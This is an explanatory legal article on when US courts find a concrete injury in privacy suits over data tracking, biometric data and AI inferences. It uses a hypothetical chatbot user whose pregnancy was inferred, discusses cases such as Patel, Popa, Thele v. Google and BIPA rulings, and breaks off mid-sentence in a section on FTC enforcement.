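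The strictest ruling was the Supreme Court's *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026), about President Trump's plan for a White House ballroom. The Trust relied on one member, a specialist in historic architecture, who visited the area about once a month and expected to find the building ugly. The majority held that she probably lacked standing because distaste and disagreement are not concrete injuries, and said that a different result would need "considerable revision" of its doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented. The ruling was an emergency order, based on the likely outcome of the case. In *The Legal Wreckage of the Supreme Court’s Ballroom Follies*, Ford (2026) complained that it left nothing to stop a building that Congress had never authorised.

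The Supreme Court applied the injury requirement less strictly in *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026). A congressman challenged a rule about counting late postal votes, and the Court let him sue without showing that the rule was likely to cost him the election or even any votes. It reasoned that a candidate suffers, "win or lose", when an election departs from the law. That sounds like the argument the 6,332 lost with, that a violation of a rule protecting them was injury enough. But the Court said candidates have a personal stake in the contest that other people lack, so the decision gives Ana little direct help. It does suggest that the justices can interpret "concrete" more broadly when they think an interest is important enough.

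The closest to a data case was the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The department had begun checking voters' citizenship against social security records, and civic and privacy groups argued that this broke federal privacy law. One group's member was a naturalised citizen whose record did not show this. The Court found that the groups probably had standing because she would probably have had to send in more proof of citizenship, not because her records were shared. The groups still lost this round because the majority thought the data sharing was probably lawful. *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (Knutson, 2026) reports that the vote was six to three.

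The chore differs from paying for flights in *Clapper*, which was not an injury, although the two seem similar. The claimants there chose to spend money because of something that might never happen, whereas officials would have demanded documents from this voter because of an error already in her record. A false AI inference that forces someone to prove the truth could therefore support a federal suit, at least for an order to stop.

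A pending case, *Salazar v. Paramount*, could also affect how many people can sue over website tracking. In October 2026 the Court heard argument about which customers can use a 1988 video rental privacy law. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* described justices worried about a flood of lawsuits, while Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, expected the privacy claimant to win. The dispute is over the statute's wording, so neither outcome need change the injury test.

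### Ana's case

Suppose that a federal statute forbade what the company did to Ana and let her sue. For the disclosure, she would first point to Kavanaugh's list, which includes the disclosure of private information. The company would answer that the traditional claim generally required the defendant to tell the public, or at least a large group, and that it had disclosed her pregnancy to only one person. Defamation requires only one listener, which is why a single business was enough for each of the 1,853. But it also requires a false statement, and what the company disclosed about Ana was true.

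She could reply that the match need not be exact, or compare her case to breach of confidence, which a doctor commits by revealing a patient's condition to even one outsider. She has a good argument, especially because she can show that the stranger saw her name and the inference together. She would not need to show that the stranger did anything with the inference.

The stored inference is much harder to establish as a concrete injury. It resembles the letter in the drawer, and proving that the company's engineers had read Ana's profile would not change that. Her best comparison is intrusion upon seclusion, which does not require disclosure because the wrong is the prying itself, as when someone opens another person's post. She would argue that the company used her questions about cheese to find out something she had chosen not to tell it. The company would say that it only read what she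 had typed into its product herself. The Supreme Court has not decided whether drawing an inference can be a form of prying, and lower courts have disagreed about related kinds of online tracking.

Unlike the 6,332, Ana can show that she knows about the record. If the discovery caused her real distress, she could try to argue that it gives her standing, a question the majority left open. The company would cite the ballroom ruling, but unlike the specialist in that case, who was upset by a building, Ana would be upset about a record of her own pregnancy.

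Her request for an injunction would be weak if the company had repaired the fault, because she would have to predict a chain of events much like the one in *Clapper*.

The outcome would matter even more in a class action, where every member needs a concrete harm to recover damages, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. If the company had inferred that 50,000 people were pregnant and leaked 300 of those inferences, the 300 people exposed could probably sue in federal court. The other 49,700 would have to persuade a judge that the inference alone had injured them.

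## How have US federal courts ruled on AI and data-tracking claims?

Many of these suits end up in California, where several of the largest technology companies have their headquarters. Federal trial judges there must follow the rulings of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states. Eleven other regional appeals courts set precedent for the rest of the country. The appeals courts don't have to follow one another's rulings, and they disagree about privacy.

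Most of the rulings below came at the start of a case, when the judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides whether they are enough to support the claim. Claimants who lose at this stage usually lose because of what they left out of the complaint.

### Collecting data and drawing inferences

In 2010 Facebook introduced Tag Suggestions, which proposed names for people in photos that users uploaded. The software mapped each face using measurements such as the distance between the eyes, then compared the map with stored templates of users' faces. Illinois users sued under BIPA because Facebook had not obtained their written consent. Facebook argued that this was a bare procedural violation.

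In *Patel v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019), Judge Sandra Ikuta of the Ninth Circuit concluded that Illinois had passed its biometric privacy rules to protect a real interest, and that Facebook's violation had harmed that interest or put it at material risk. Facebook could use a face template to pick someone out of the hundreds of millions of photos uploaded every day, and she thought the template might also be used to identify people from street cameras or unlock their phones. The users didn't have to wait for any of these uses, because making a template without consent already invaded their private affairs. She contrasted this with a case in which a car park had illegally printed a card's full expiry date on a receipt. The customer had no injury because only he saw the receipt.

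*Patel* is probably the closest a federal appeals court has come to ruling on AI inference, and it helps Ana. Facebook computed the face templates from photos people had chosen to upload, much as the chatbot company inferred Ana's pregnancy from messages she had chosen to type. However, Ikuta relied partly on the Illinois legislature's decision to protect face data in particular, so Ana would want a statute that protected health inferences just as specifically. A suit filed in June 2026 may test how far the reasoning extends. According to Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*, Virginia residents allege that Google's doorbells and security cameras store the faceprints of people who walk past.

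The Ninth Circuit took a stricter approach to recorded browsing. Ashley Popa sued under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law after looking at pet supplies on a shop's website that used Microsoft Clarity, the replay tool also found on some chatbots. Clarity recorded her clicks and mouse movements so that the shop could watch her visit like a video. In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), Judge Jed Rakoff held that she had no concrete injury. He wrote that Clarity had gathered, at most, her pet-shop preferences and street name, and compared it to a shop clerk who watches customers to see which aisles are popular.

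Popa argued that Pennsylvania had made privacy a legal right, so any violation of its law was an injury. Rakoff disagreed. He wrote that American judges had traditionally recognised four specific privacy wrongs rather than a general right to privacy, and that a claimant must show a harm similar to one of those four. Popa had mainly relied on two of them, intrusion and publicity given to private facts, and both require something "highly offensive" to a reasonable person.

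The law professor Eric Goldman objected in *Ninth Circuit Dismisses “Session Replay” Lawsuit* that a clerk is unlikely to record what a shopper says to other people, whereas session replay will. MediaPost's *Microsoft Won't Face Privacy Suit Over 'Session Replay,' Court Confirms* quotes a broader objection from Popa's lawyers, who said the law had long protected people's affairs from prying eyes, "whether those affairs are sensitive or not". They have a point about intrusion, since someone who opens a stranger's post has pried even if the envelope contains a gas bill. But the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands, and the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, reached a similar result in a suit against the video game shop GameStop.

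Rakoff left open the possibility of claims over Clarity when it captures "sensitive medical or financial information". A user who could prove that a chatbot had sent Clarity her question about pregnancy tests would have a much stronger case than Popa had.

Judges in California have dismissed a series of tracking suits since then:

- In October 2025, a judge dismissed a suit by readers of Politico over the collection of their device and browser types, as Inside Privacy's *Court Applies Popa to Dismiss CIPA Pen Register Claim* reported.
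- In April 2026, readers of USA Today lost over internet addresses, location and browser type. According to McCullough, a lawyer whose firm defends companies in such cases, the judge also rejected their argument that the publisher had profited unfairly from the data.
- In October 2026, visitors to Crypto.com lost although they said that the site had let outsiders track them after they rejected cookies. The judge found the information not sensitive enough, according to Law360's *Crypto.com Beats Website Users' Tracking Suit, For Now*.
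- Drivers lost a suit against Meta over data from California's motor vehicle department. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Suit Against Meta Over Data Collection From DMV* (2026) lists the identities of people who applied for disabled placards among the data at issue, but the judge said the lead claimants had not shown that Meta got anything personal or embarrassing, as Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit* reported.

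A New York judge similarly dismissed a suit against an AI-powered marketing platform that allegedly collected and sold email addresses and device information. The plaintiffs said in August 2026 that they would ask the judge to reconsider, according to Mealey's *Web Users Ask Judge To Reconsider Dismissal Of Class Action Suit* (2026).

Courts have let some of these suits proceed. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit let Facebook users sue because the company had followed them around the web after they logged out and had compiled what the court called a "cradle-to-grave profile". Rakoff left that ruling in place, since those users had described extensive tracking of their own browsing. WilmerHale's *Year in Review* reports that a 2025 suit against LiveRamp survived dismissal. LiveRamp is a data broker accused of using AI tools to combine and sell information about people from online and offline sources.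 Law360's *Google Users' Atty Fee To Be In 'Realm' Of $147M, Judge Says* mentions a jury's $425 million verdict against Google for unlawfully collecting user data, which shows how much money can be at stake when a case gets past the early stages.

These results suggest that Ana's chances depend on which information the judge considers. A judge who looked only at her individual messages might dismiss the case, because a question about cheese is no more embarrassing than a search for dog food. The sensitive fact is her pregnancy, which the company inferred by combining the messages. The profile cases give her some support for arguing that the judge should consider that inference instead.

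### Keeping data

Derek Gubala signed up for Time Warner's cable service in 2004 and gave the company his date of birth, address, phone numbers, Social Security number and credit card details. He cancelled two years later. In 2014 he asked what the company still held and learned that it had kept everything, according to Judge Richard Posner's opinion in *Derek Gubala v. Time Warner Cable, Inc* (2017). Federal law requires cable companies to destroy personal information they no longer need, and Gubala sought an injunction to enforce that requirement.

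The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that Gubala had no standing. It accepted that there was "unquestionably a risk of harm", but he had not alleged that Time Warner had leaked or lost his data or planned to give it away, according to the law firm Benesch.

Three years after *Gubala*, the same court held in *Raven Fox v. Dakkota Integrated Systems* (2020) that keeping biometric data unlawfully was as real an injury as collecting it unlawfully. Raven Fox had clocked in and out of work at Dakkota, a car parts supplier, by scanning her hand. She alleged that Dakkota kept her handprint after she left, in breach of BIPA. Chief Judge Diane Sykes, who had also sat on the *Gubala* panel, wrote the opinion.

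The court distinguished Fox's case from Gubala's partly by the type of data, since a person can cancel a compromised credit card but can't replace a compromised handprint. Fox had also alleged that Dakkota unlawfully shared her data with outsiders. Justia's *Fox v. Dakkota Integrated Systems, LLC* (2020) notes that another company's database held the scans. Gubala's data, as far as anyone knew, had never left Time Warner.

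The first distinction, that biometric data can't be changed, is less clear than it looks, because Gubala couldn't change his date of birth either. The alleged sharing also makes *Fox* a weaker precedent for someone who complains only that a company kept her data. Unusually, the defendant, Dakkota, argued for federal jurisdiction, because it wanted the case out of state court. Meal, Visser and Gelsomini (2021) pointed out in *7th Circ. Privacy Ruling Could Expand Article III Standing* that the decision made it easier for defendants to move BIPA cases to federal court.

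Both decisions came before 2021, when the Supreme Court held that TransUnion's unsent files did not count as an injury. That ruling fits *Gubala* better than the other decision. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected an argument that the government injures people simply by keeping information it obtained illegally. Claimants had to show "something beyond retention alone", such as a material risk of tangible harm or a traditional invasion of privacy.

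Ana could argue that her pregnancy is more like a handprint than a card number, because she can never change the fact that she was pregnant. But if the company only kept the inference, she couldn't allege that it was shared, as Fox did with her handprint. Her better argument would be that the intrusion began when the company inferred her pregnancy and continued while it kept the inference.

### Data breaches

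A plaintiff whose stolen data has already been used for fraud can usually show an injury, although she still has to trace the fraud to the breach. Courts disagree more when nobody has misused the data yet.

The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, decided two data-breach cases differently because only one involved evidence of misuse. In *Tsao v. Captiva MVP Restaurant Partners* (2021), hackers had broken into a restaurant chain's payment system, and a customer cancelled his cards as a precaution. He lost because he had no evidence of misuse and, as in *Clapper*, couldn't create an injury by guarding against a speculative one. In *Green-Cooper v. Brinker International* (2023), criminals had put the card details of Chili's restaurant customers up for sale on the dark web. The court counted that as misuse, so customers whose details were on sale could sue without waiting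 for a fraudulent purchase.

The Second Circuit, which includes New York, went further in *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023). A hacker had obtained a former employee's name and social security number, but she knew of no misuse. The court held that the exposure itself was a concrete injury because it resembled the publication of private facts. In a case about drivers' licence numbers, the Seventh Circuit took a narrower view of which facts are private and did not consider the numbers embarrassing or intimate. In *Ninth Circuit takes cautious approach to privacy and data security standing*, Dempsey describes the Ninth Circuit as slightly stricter than some other circuits on both data breaches and tracking.

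Most breach cases are about financial harm, so judges ask what a thief could do with the data. A thief could do little with the information that Ana is pregnant, so a claim based on the risk of fraud would probably fail. A claim based on the exposure itself is more promising, because a pregnancy is much more intimate than a licence number.

Federal appeals courts also disagree about how closely Ana's harm must match a traditional one. In a case about a debt collector, the Eleventh Circuit required the claimant to satisfy every element of the traditional publicity claim, and he failed because the collector had not made his information public. The Third Circuit asks instead whether the harm is of the same kind. Ana would do better under that test, but the Third Circuit has also said that a disclosure that stays out of public view is unlikely to cause the kind of humiliation the traditional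 claim addresses.

### Gemini in Gmail

The clearest recent ruling on a consumer AI system is *Thele v. Google* (2026). Google used to leave its AI model, Gemini, off in Gmail, Chat (messaging) and Meet (video calls) unless users turned it on. The complaint alleged that Google later turned it on by default, so users had to find the setting to turn it off. Thomas Thele said nobody had told him about the change or asked for his consent. He wanted to represent everyone in the United States whose messages Gemini had tracked as a result.

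The complaint alleged that Gemini could learn about people's financial and medical records, jobs, political and religious affiliations, relatives and social habits, among other things, according to National Law Review. But it did not identify any particular message that Gemini had read. In January 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the claimants had alleged neither access to their data nor harm (Clough, 2026, *Google Moves To Toss Privacy Suit Alleging AI Spying*).

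Judge Noel Wise agreed in July. Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends technology companies, quotes her central reasoning, that the complaint described what Gemini "could have" accessed but not "what – if any – personal data Gemini actually accessed or used". Wise also said the claimants had seen no evidence of their data in targeted advertisements, personalised suggestions or other changes to their services, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026).

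The judge separately refused to let the two plaintiffs seek an injunction, because they could remove any future threat by turning Gemini off. This makes sense for them, since they plainly knew about the setting by the time they sued. But it also means that hardly anyone could get an injunction against a hidden default, because anyone who knows enough to sue can also switch it off. Switching it off also doesn't undo anything that Gemini has already read. Ana would have the same difficulty if she asked a federal judge to stop the company making new inferences about her, since she could stop using the chatbot. An order to delete the old inference would be different, because she can't delete it herself.

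Wise gave the claimants 21 days to rewrite their complaint. MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported in August that the amended complaint accused Google of secretly enabling Gemini to scan private emails, messages and video chats. The court does not appear to have ruled on the amended complaint. The July ruling does not bind other judges because it came from a trial court.

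### What a system could do

In February 2025, another judge in the same district had let *Ambriz v. Google* proceed because of what Google's technology could do. Businesses use Google's Cloud Contact Center AI to talk to callers, or to transcribe calls and suggest answers to human staff. Callers sued under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 wiretapping law that provides $5,000 in damages per violation.

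The Act forbids an outsider to listen in on a conversation without consent. The parties disagreed about whether Google was an outsider or had merely supplied a tool. Google called its product "the modern equivalent of a tape recorder", and a business that records its own calls is not an outsider to them. Judges had developed two tests for software companies, one that treats a company as an outsider only if it uses the recordings for its own purposes, and another that requires only that it be able to do so.

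Judge Rita Lin chose the second test. As Frost Brown Todd's *CIPA Litigation and the “Technological Capability” to Violate California’s Privacy Laws* explains, one clause of the Act already covers using what an eavesdropper hears, so she saw no reason to require use under the other clauses. California's highest court had also never considered what an eavesdropper intended to do with a conversation. The plaintiffs therefore only had to allege that Google was capable of training its models on the calls. WSGR Data Advisor's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) reports that another judge adopted the same test in a suit by a woman who called Domino's to order a pizza. She thought she was speaking to an employee, but the AI company ConverseNow was allegedly recording her name, address and card details.

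Aiello, in *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, argues that *Ambriz* and *Popa* set incompatible standards, because *Ambriz* bases liability on what a technology could do, while *Popa* requires proof of what it did. Aiello expects the Ninth Circuit to have to choose between them, but acknowledges that the two rulings answered different legal questions. In *Ambriz*, Lin decided what the callers had to allege under California's statute. In *Popa*, Rakoff decided whether Popa could bring her claim in federal court. A legislature can forbid a company to listen in on calls that it could exploit, even though a caller who only asked about opening hours might have no concrete injury.

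"Capability" also referred to different things in *Ambriz* and *Thele*. The callers in *Ambriz* alleged that Google's system had transcribed their calls, but what Google did with the transcripts afterwards was uncertain. Thele could not say whether Gemini had read his messages at all, so a judge could agree with Lin and still dismiss his complaint. Even in *Patel*, where Ikuta discussed many things that Facebook might do with a face template, Facebook had already made the templates.

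A week after the *Popa* ruling, Lin applied the injury requirement and found that DoorDash customers had standing to sue Amplitude, an analytics company, for allegedly compiling dossiers on them, as Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash Consumers Must Arbitrate Amplitude Data Privacy Claims* (2025) reported. But she sent the dispute to private arbitration because of the terms the customers had accepted from DoorDash.

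Aiello's point about the practical consequences is better supported, because a defendant can raise standing at any time. Microsoft's motion in *Popa* did not mention standing, but the dismissal covered Microsoft too. Callers have one advantage over website visitors, since tapping a telephone line has long been a standard example of intrusion, but they would still be wise to tell the judge what they said on the phone.

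### The problem of proof

Claimants usually get a company's internal records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. A claimant who loses on standing at the outset never reaches discovery. Thele knew what was in his emails, but Google was far better placed to know which of them Gemini had processed. He needed that information to avoid dismissal, but he could not demand it until discovery.

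The signs Wise looked for make this harder. A user whose messages are read by a system that then shows her an advert for prams has evidence of what it inferred, but she has none if the system stores the same inference without acting on it. A company that does less with the data may well deserve a smaller penalty, but the user's inability to see what happened is a poor reason to think that nothing happened.

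Claims that reach the evidence stage can still fail. In California, a shopper complained that an outside company had intercepted her messages to a retailer's chat box. She lost because she had no evidence that the defendant had read the messages, or tried to, while they were in transit. Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses Wiretapping Claims Regarding Retailer's Website Chat Feature* (2026) presents the loss as a failure to prove what the statute required, so it was not a ruling on standing.

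Evidence from discovery can also undermine a claimant's standing. In *Cobbs v. PetMed Express* (2026), two customers of an online veterinary pharmacy survived an early motion to dismiss. Later evidence showed their "utter disregard" for the information they called private, according to Inside Class Actions' *Letting the Cat Out of the Bag* (2026), and a Florida judge concluded that they had no standing. If Ana had announced her pregnancy on social media before the stranger saw it, the company could use the announcement to challenge her standing.

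Defendants reply that courts can't try hypothetical conduct. Google told Wise that the claimants had not alleged "that any specific communication of theirs was ever accessed". An email provider can always technically read its customers' mail, and a phone maker could probably record its customers' conversations. If that ability were enough, anyone could sue these companies without a reason to think they had used it. Discovery is expensive, and a company facing a class of millions might settle a baseless claim to avoid it.

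This is a good argument against suits based on capability alone, but whether it fits Thele's case depends on how Gemini works. If Gemini reads messages only when a user asks for help, switching it on may have exposed nothing. If it processes every message as it arrives, what Thele complained about had almost certainly happened to him, even though he couldn't name the emails. A federal judge can allow limited discovery on standing instead of dismissing such a suit or opening all of Google's files, and a few questions about when Gemini reads mail might settle the matter at little expense.

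The pending suit over Meta's AI glasses followed press reports that contractors in Kenya had reviewed footage from users' glasses, some of it intimate. Unlike Thele, the claimants can therefore point to reports that people viewed recordings, but they may still have to show that someone watched theirs.

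## What can Americans do when a federal court finds no injury?

Article III limits only the federal courts, so a state can let people sue in its own courts without the kind of injury that a federal judge would require. State judges can usually hear claims under federal statutes too. Justice Thomas noted in a footnote to his TransUnion dissent that the company's victory might therefore do it little good, because people whom the federal courts turned away could sue in state court instead. Ana would still need a statute that covers what happened to her and a state court willing to apply it for someone who has lost nothing.

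### The Illinois biometric law

The best-known statute of this kind is the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of the hand or face. Before a company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get written consent. It must keep the data secure, and publish and follow a schedule for destroying it. It may not sell the data or, with a few exceptions, disclose it without consent. "Any person aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose, or for actual losses if those are higher.

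On a school trip to a Six Flags amusement park in 2014, 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach had to scan his thumb to get a season pass. His mother found out about the scan when she asked him for the paperwork. Nobody had asked either of them for written consent. Alexander never went back, but the company kept his thumbprint. As far as anyone knew, he had suffered no harm.

An Illinois appeals court thought a "technical violation" like this did not make anyone aggrieved. All seven judges of the Illinois Supreme Court disagreed in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019). Illinois courts had held since 1913 that a person is aggrieved when someone invades their legal rights, and the legislature had expressly required actual damage in other statutes but not in this one. The judges also reasoned that private lawsuits are BIPA's only enforcement mechanism, so if people had to wait for harm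 before suing, companies would have little reason to comply until the harm was done, and a stolen thumbprint can't be replaced.

The court called the loss of control over a thumbprint a "real and significant" injury. On its reasoning, Alexander was injured at the moment of the violation, so the court did not quite say that uninjured people may sue.

BIPA would not help Ana, because a model that infers her pregnancy from typed messages is not using biometric data. If she had spoken to the chatbot and the company had made a voiceprint without her consent, she could have claimed at least $1,000 for the voiceprint but nothing for the inference about her pregnancy.

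### Damages for every scan

Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant, where employees scanned their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use the computers. The company did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after BIPA took effect. White Castle argued that it could have violated the law only once, at her first scan after the law took effect. The Illinois Supreme Court held by four votes to three in *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023) that she had a new claim every time the company scanned her finger or sent the scan to its contractor.

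White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former employees, according to Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023). That is about $1.8 million each for a practice that had caused most of them no harm they could identify. The court's majority replied that judges did not have to award damages, and that the legislature should address any excessive awards.

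Illinois amended its Biometric Information Privacy Act in August 2024. A company that repeatedly takes the same biometric data from the same person in the same way now commits a single violation, and the person can recover damages for it at most once. The same applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient.

Lawyers then disagreed about whether the change applied to cases already filed. Reginald Clay alleged that the Union Pacific railway had scanned his fingerprint about 1,500 times, which could have entitled him to $7.5 million under the old rule, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. In April 2026 the federal appeals court that covers Illinois ruled that the new limit applied to his case. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that the court saw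 the amendment as changing the remedy, not what companies may do. State judges do not have to follow a federal court's reading of state law, and Illinois's appeals courts had not yet ruled on the point, according to Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit holds BIPA damages amendment applies retroactively*.

Smaller sums may also keep more of these cases in state court. A defendant can usually move a large class action to federal court only if more than $5 million is at stake. At $5,000 a person, a class now needs more than 1,000 people to exceed that amount.

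### Clearview argues that it caused an injury

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from social media, scanned each face, and sold access to a search tool that identifies people from a picture. Many of its customers are police forces. After the *New York Times* reported on the company in January 2020, Melissa Thornley and others sued it under BIPA in an Illinois state court.

Clearview moved the case to federal court. Thornley dropped it and filed a narrower one in state court, alleging only that Clearview had unlawfully profited from people's face data. She sued on behalf of people who had suffered "no injury" apart from the violation of the statute. Clearview moved that case to federal court as well. To keep it there, Clearview had to argue that it had injured the people whose privacy it was accused of violating, while Thornley argued that it had not.

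In *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), the Seventh Circuit sent Thornley's case back to Illinois state court, as she wanted. Judge Diane Wood compared the ban on profiting from biometric data to a federal ban on selling parts of eagles, since both are meant to suppress a market. Thornley had not said how Clearview's sales harmed her in particular. She could have alleged that they spread her data to more people, but she left this out to avoid federal court, and Wood held that she was free to do so.

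This gives a company a reason to be careful about arguing that the claimant wasn't injured. If the claimant chose federal court, winning that argument ends the federal case, though the claimant may be able to file again in state court. If the company moved the case from state court, the federal judge sends it back, and the company has to defend the claim in a court that may not require an injury.

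This tactic also has drawbacks for claimants. Thornley's class excluded anyone with an injury to report, and she could hardly ask the state judge for compensation for harms she had told a federal judge did not exist. The tactic works when the law provides a fixed sum.

### State courts can require an injury too

Illinois has since made it harder to bring some claims without an injury. A Walgreens store gave Calley Fausett receipts that showed ten digits of her prepaid card number, though federal law allows only five. She sued in state court, and an appeals court let her case proceed because it saw no difference between her claim and Alexander Rosenbach's.

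In *Fausett v. Walgreen Co.* (2025), the Illinois Supreme Court noted that BIPA gives any person aggrieved a right to sue, while the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which sets the damages for receipt violations, makes a company "liable to that consumer" but never expressly says the consumer may sue. Illinois requires a concrete injury when a statute doesn't say who can sue, and Fausett had none.

This distinction is thin, since it is hard to see why Congress would make a company liable to a consumer who could not collect. It also undermines Thomas's footnote in the case he was writing about, because the 6,332 people whose files TransUnion never sent out relied on the same part of the Act. An Illinois judge would now require them to show a concrete injury, just as the Supreme Court did. In May 2026 a Chicago judge extended the reasoning to the federal debt collection law and dismissed a class action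 over a barcode and other markings on an envelope, according to Orrick's *Illinois court extends state supreme court FCRA standing ruling* (2026).

The court also left open whether claimants need a concrete injury even when a statute specifies who can sue. Fitzgerald, an appellate lawyer in Chicago, thinks this puts broad readings of *Rosenbach* "on shaky ground". BIPA claims look safer, because the *Rosenbach* judges said the violation was a real injury. Claims under a future Illinois privacy law might be more vulnerable if the law included less explanation of why the data matters.

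Illinois does favor claimants in one respect, because the defendant has to plead and prove a lack of standing, whereas in federal court the claimant has to establish standing. That might help someone like Thomas Thele, who couldn't find out which of his emails Gemini had read, but it did not help a patient whose clinic told her that an intruder might have seen her Social Security number. The Illinois Supreme Court held in January 2025 that she could not sue because nobody had misused her information, according to Inside Class Actions' *Illinois Supreme Court Rules That Plaintiff Lacks Standing* (2025). Her main evidence, the clinic's letter, did not say that the intruder had taken anything.

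### California and Washington

Two California laws specify dollar amounts for damages. The wiretapping law from the call-centre suit against Google lets a claimant recover $5,000 or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater, even if there were no actual damages. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people sue after some data breaches caused by poor security. It originally allowed $100 to $750 per person for each incident, and the state raised the range to $107 to $799 in 2025 to account for inflation.

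Neither law suits Ana very well. The chatbot company was the other party to her conversation, so the wiretapping law would work better against an outside company whose tracking tool copied her messages. The data breach provision covers medical information, but California defines that as information about someone's medical history or about treatment or diagnosis by a health professional. A chatbot's guess based on her questions about cheese may not qualify.

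In California, as in Illinois, whether a plaintiff must show an injury depends on the statute. The state's constitution has no equivalent of Article III. But in *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022), a state appeals court held that a job applicant could not sue over a background check form that he said broke the Fair Credit Reporting Act, because the form had not harmed him. Other California appeals panels have since let debtors claim statutory damages under state debt laws without an injury.

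Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is the law that best describes what happened to Ana. It protects health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning, and specifically covers reproductive health. A company generally needs consent to collect such information for anything beyond the service the person asked for. Ana could sue over a violation, but only through the state's general consumer protection law, which requires an injury to her "business or property" and does not count distress. Washington law therefore recognises the wrong more clearly than any federal statute does, but the injury she must show may be harder to prove than the one Article III requires. The state's attorney general could sue without proving an injury to business or property.

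A more generous injury rule also doesn't help a complaint that lacks facts. In 2025 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed wiretapping claims that ByteDance, which then owned TikTok, had used people's data to train AI. WilmerHale reports that the judge found the allegations too speculative without more detail about what the company had intercepted or disclosed. The judge ruled on the merits of the complaint, and a state judge could well have ruled the same way.

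### The Federal Trade Commission

In his concurrence in *Thornley*, Judge David Hamilton predicted that if federal courts kept turning away consumers with intangible injuries, Congress would have to rely more on federal agencies, which face no standing obstacles. For most consumer businesses, that agency is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices.

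A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If Ana's company had promised not to draw conclusions about its users' health, breaking that promise would be enough to make the practice deceptive.

If the company had promised nothing, the FTC would probably have to call the inference unfair, which is harder. Since 1994, a federal statute has required the agency to show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, "substantial injury" to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

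The FTC and the courts disagreed about this test in the case of LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Georgia. A file-sharing program on an employee's computer had exposed a file with names, Social Security numbers and test codes for about 9,300 patients. A security company found and downloaded the file. Nobody proved that anyone else had downloaded it, or that any patient had suffered identity theft.

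An administrative judge at the FTC dismissed the agency's case against LabMD in 2015 because harm was possible but not "likely". The commissioners reversed that decision in 2016, holding that exposing sensitive medical information was a substantial injury by itself and that a small chance of serious harm could also be enough. The Eleventh Circuit doubted both points when it suspended the commissioners' order later that year. In 2018 it struck down the order because the FTC had told LabMD to make its security reasonable without saying what to do. The court assumed, without deciding, that there had been an injury.

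If the commissioners were right, the agency could act over the disclosure of Ana's pregnancy to one stranger. Their reasoning would not obviously extend to the stored inference, which nobody outside the company saw. Ana also could not make the agency act, because it chooses its own cases. The agency usually can't impose a fine for a first violation of the general ban. It normally gets an order that controls the company's conduct for years, and it can seek fines if the company breaks the order.

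### Deleting the model

The FTC has sometimes ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on, but the feature was on by default for many of them. The company also used some of their photos to develop its technology. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the face recognition models and algorithms it had built with users' photos. Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues, in *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for AI*, saw the case as a sign that regulators would be willing to make companies scrap models. In 2023 the agency imposed a similar requirement on Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

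This remedy avoids the difficulty of removing one person's data from a model's parameters. It also takes away what the company gained, so nobody needs to work out what each user lost. But Everalbum's models were small and specialised. The FTC has not tried to order the deletion of a general chatbot because its training data included some unlawfully obtained messages. Such an order would destroy a model that cost far more to build and that many other people use.

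The agency may be moving away from this remedy. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms was seen as among "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

### Enforcement since 2025

President Trump's administration has told the FTC to go easier on AI companies. An executive order of January 2025 required federal agencies to review earlier AI measures that conflicted with its policy (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). The AI Action Plan that followed in July called for a review of the FTC's existing orders. In December 2025 the agency withdrew its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. This was the first order it set aside under the plan, and Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) calls such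 a step uncommon when the company has not asked for it. The Rytr case was not about privacy, but Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes from it that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair.

The FTC has continued to bring deception cases:

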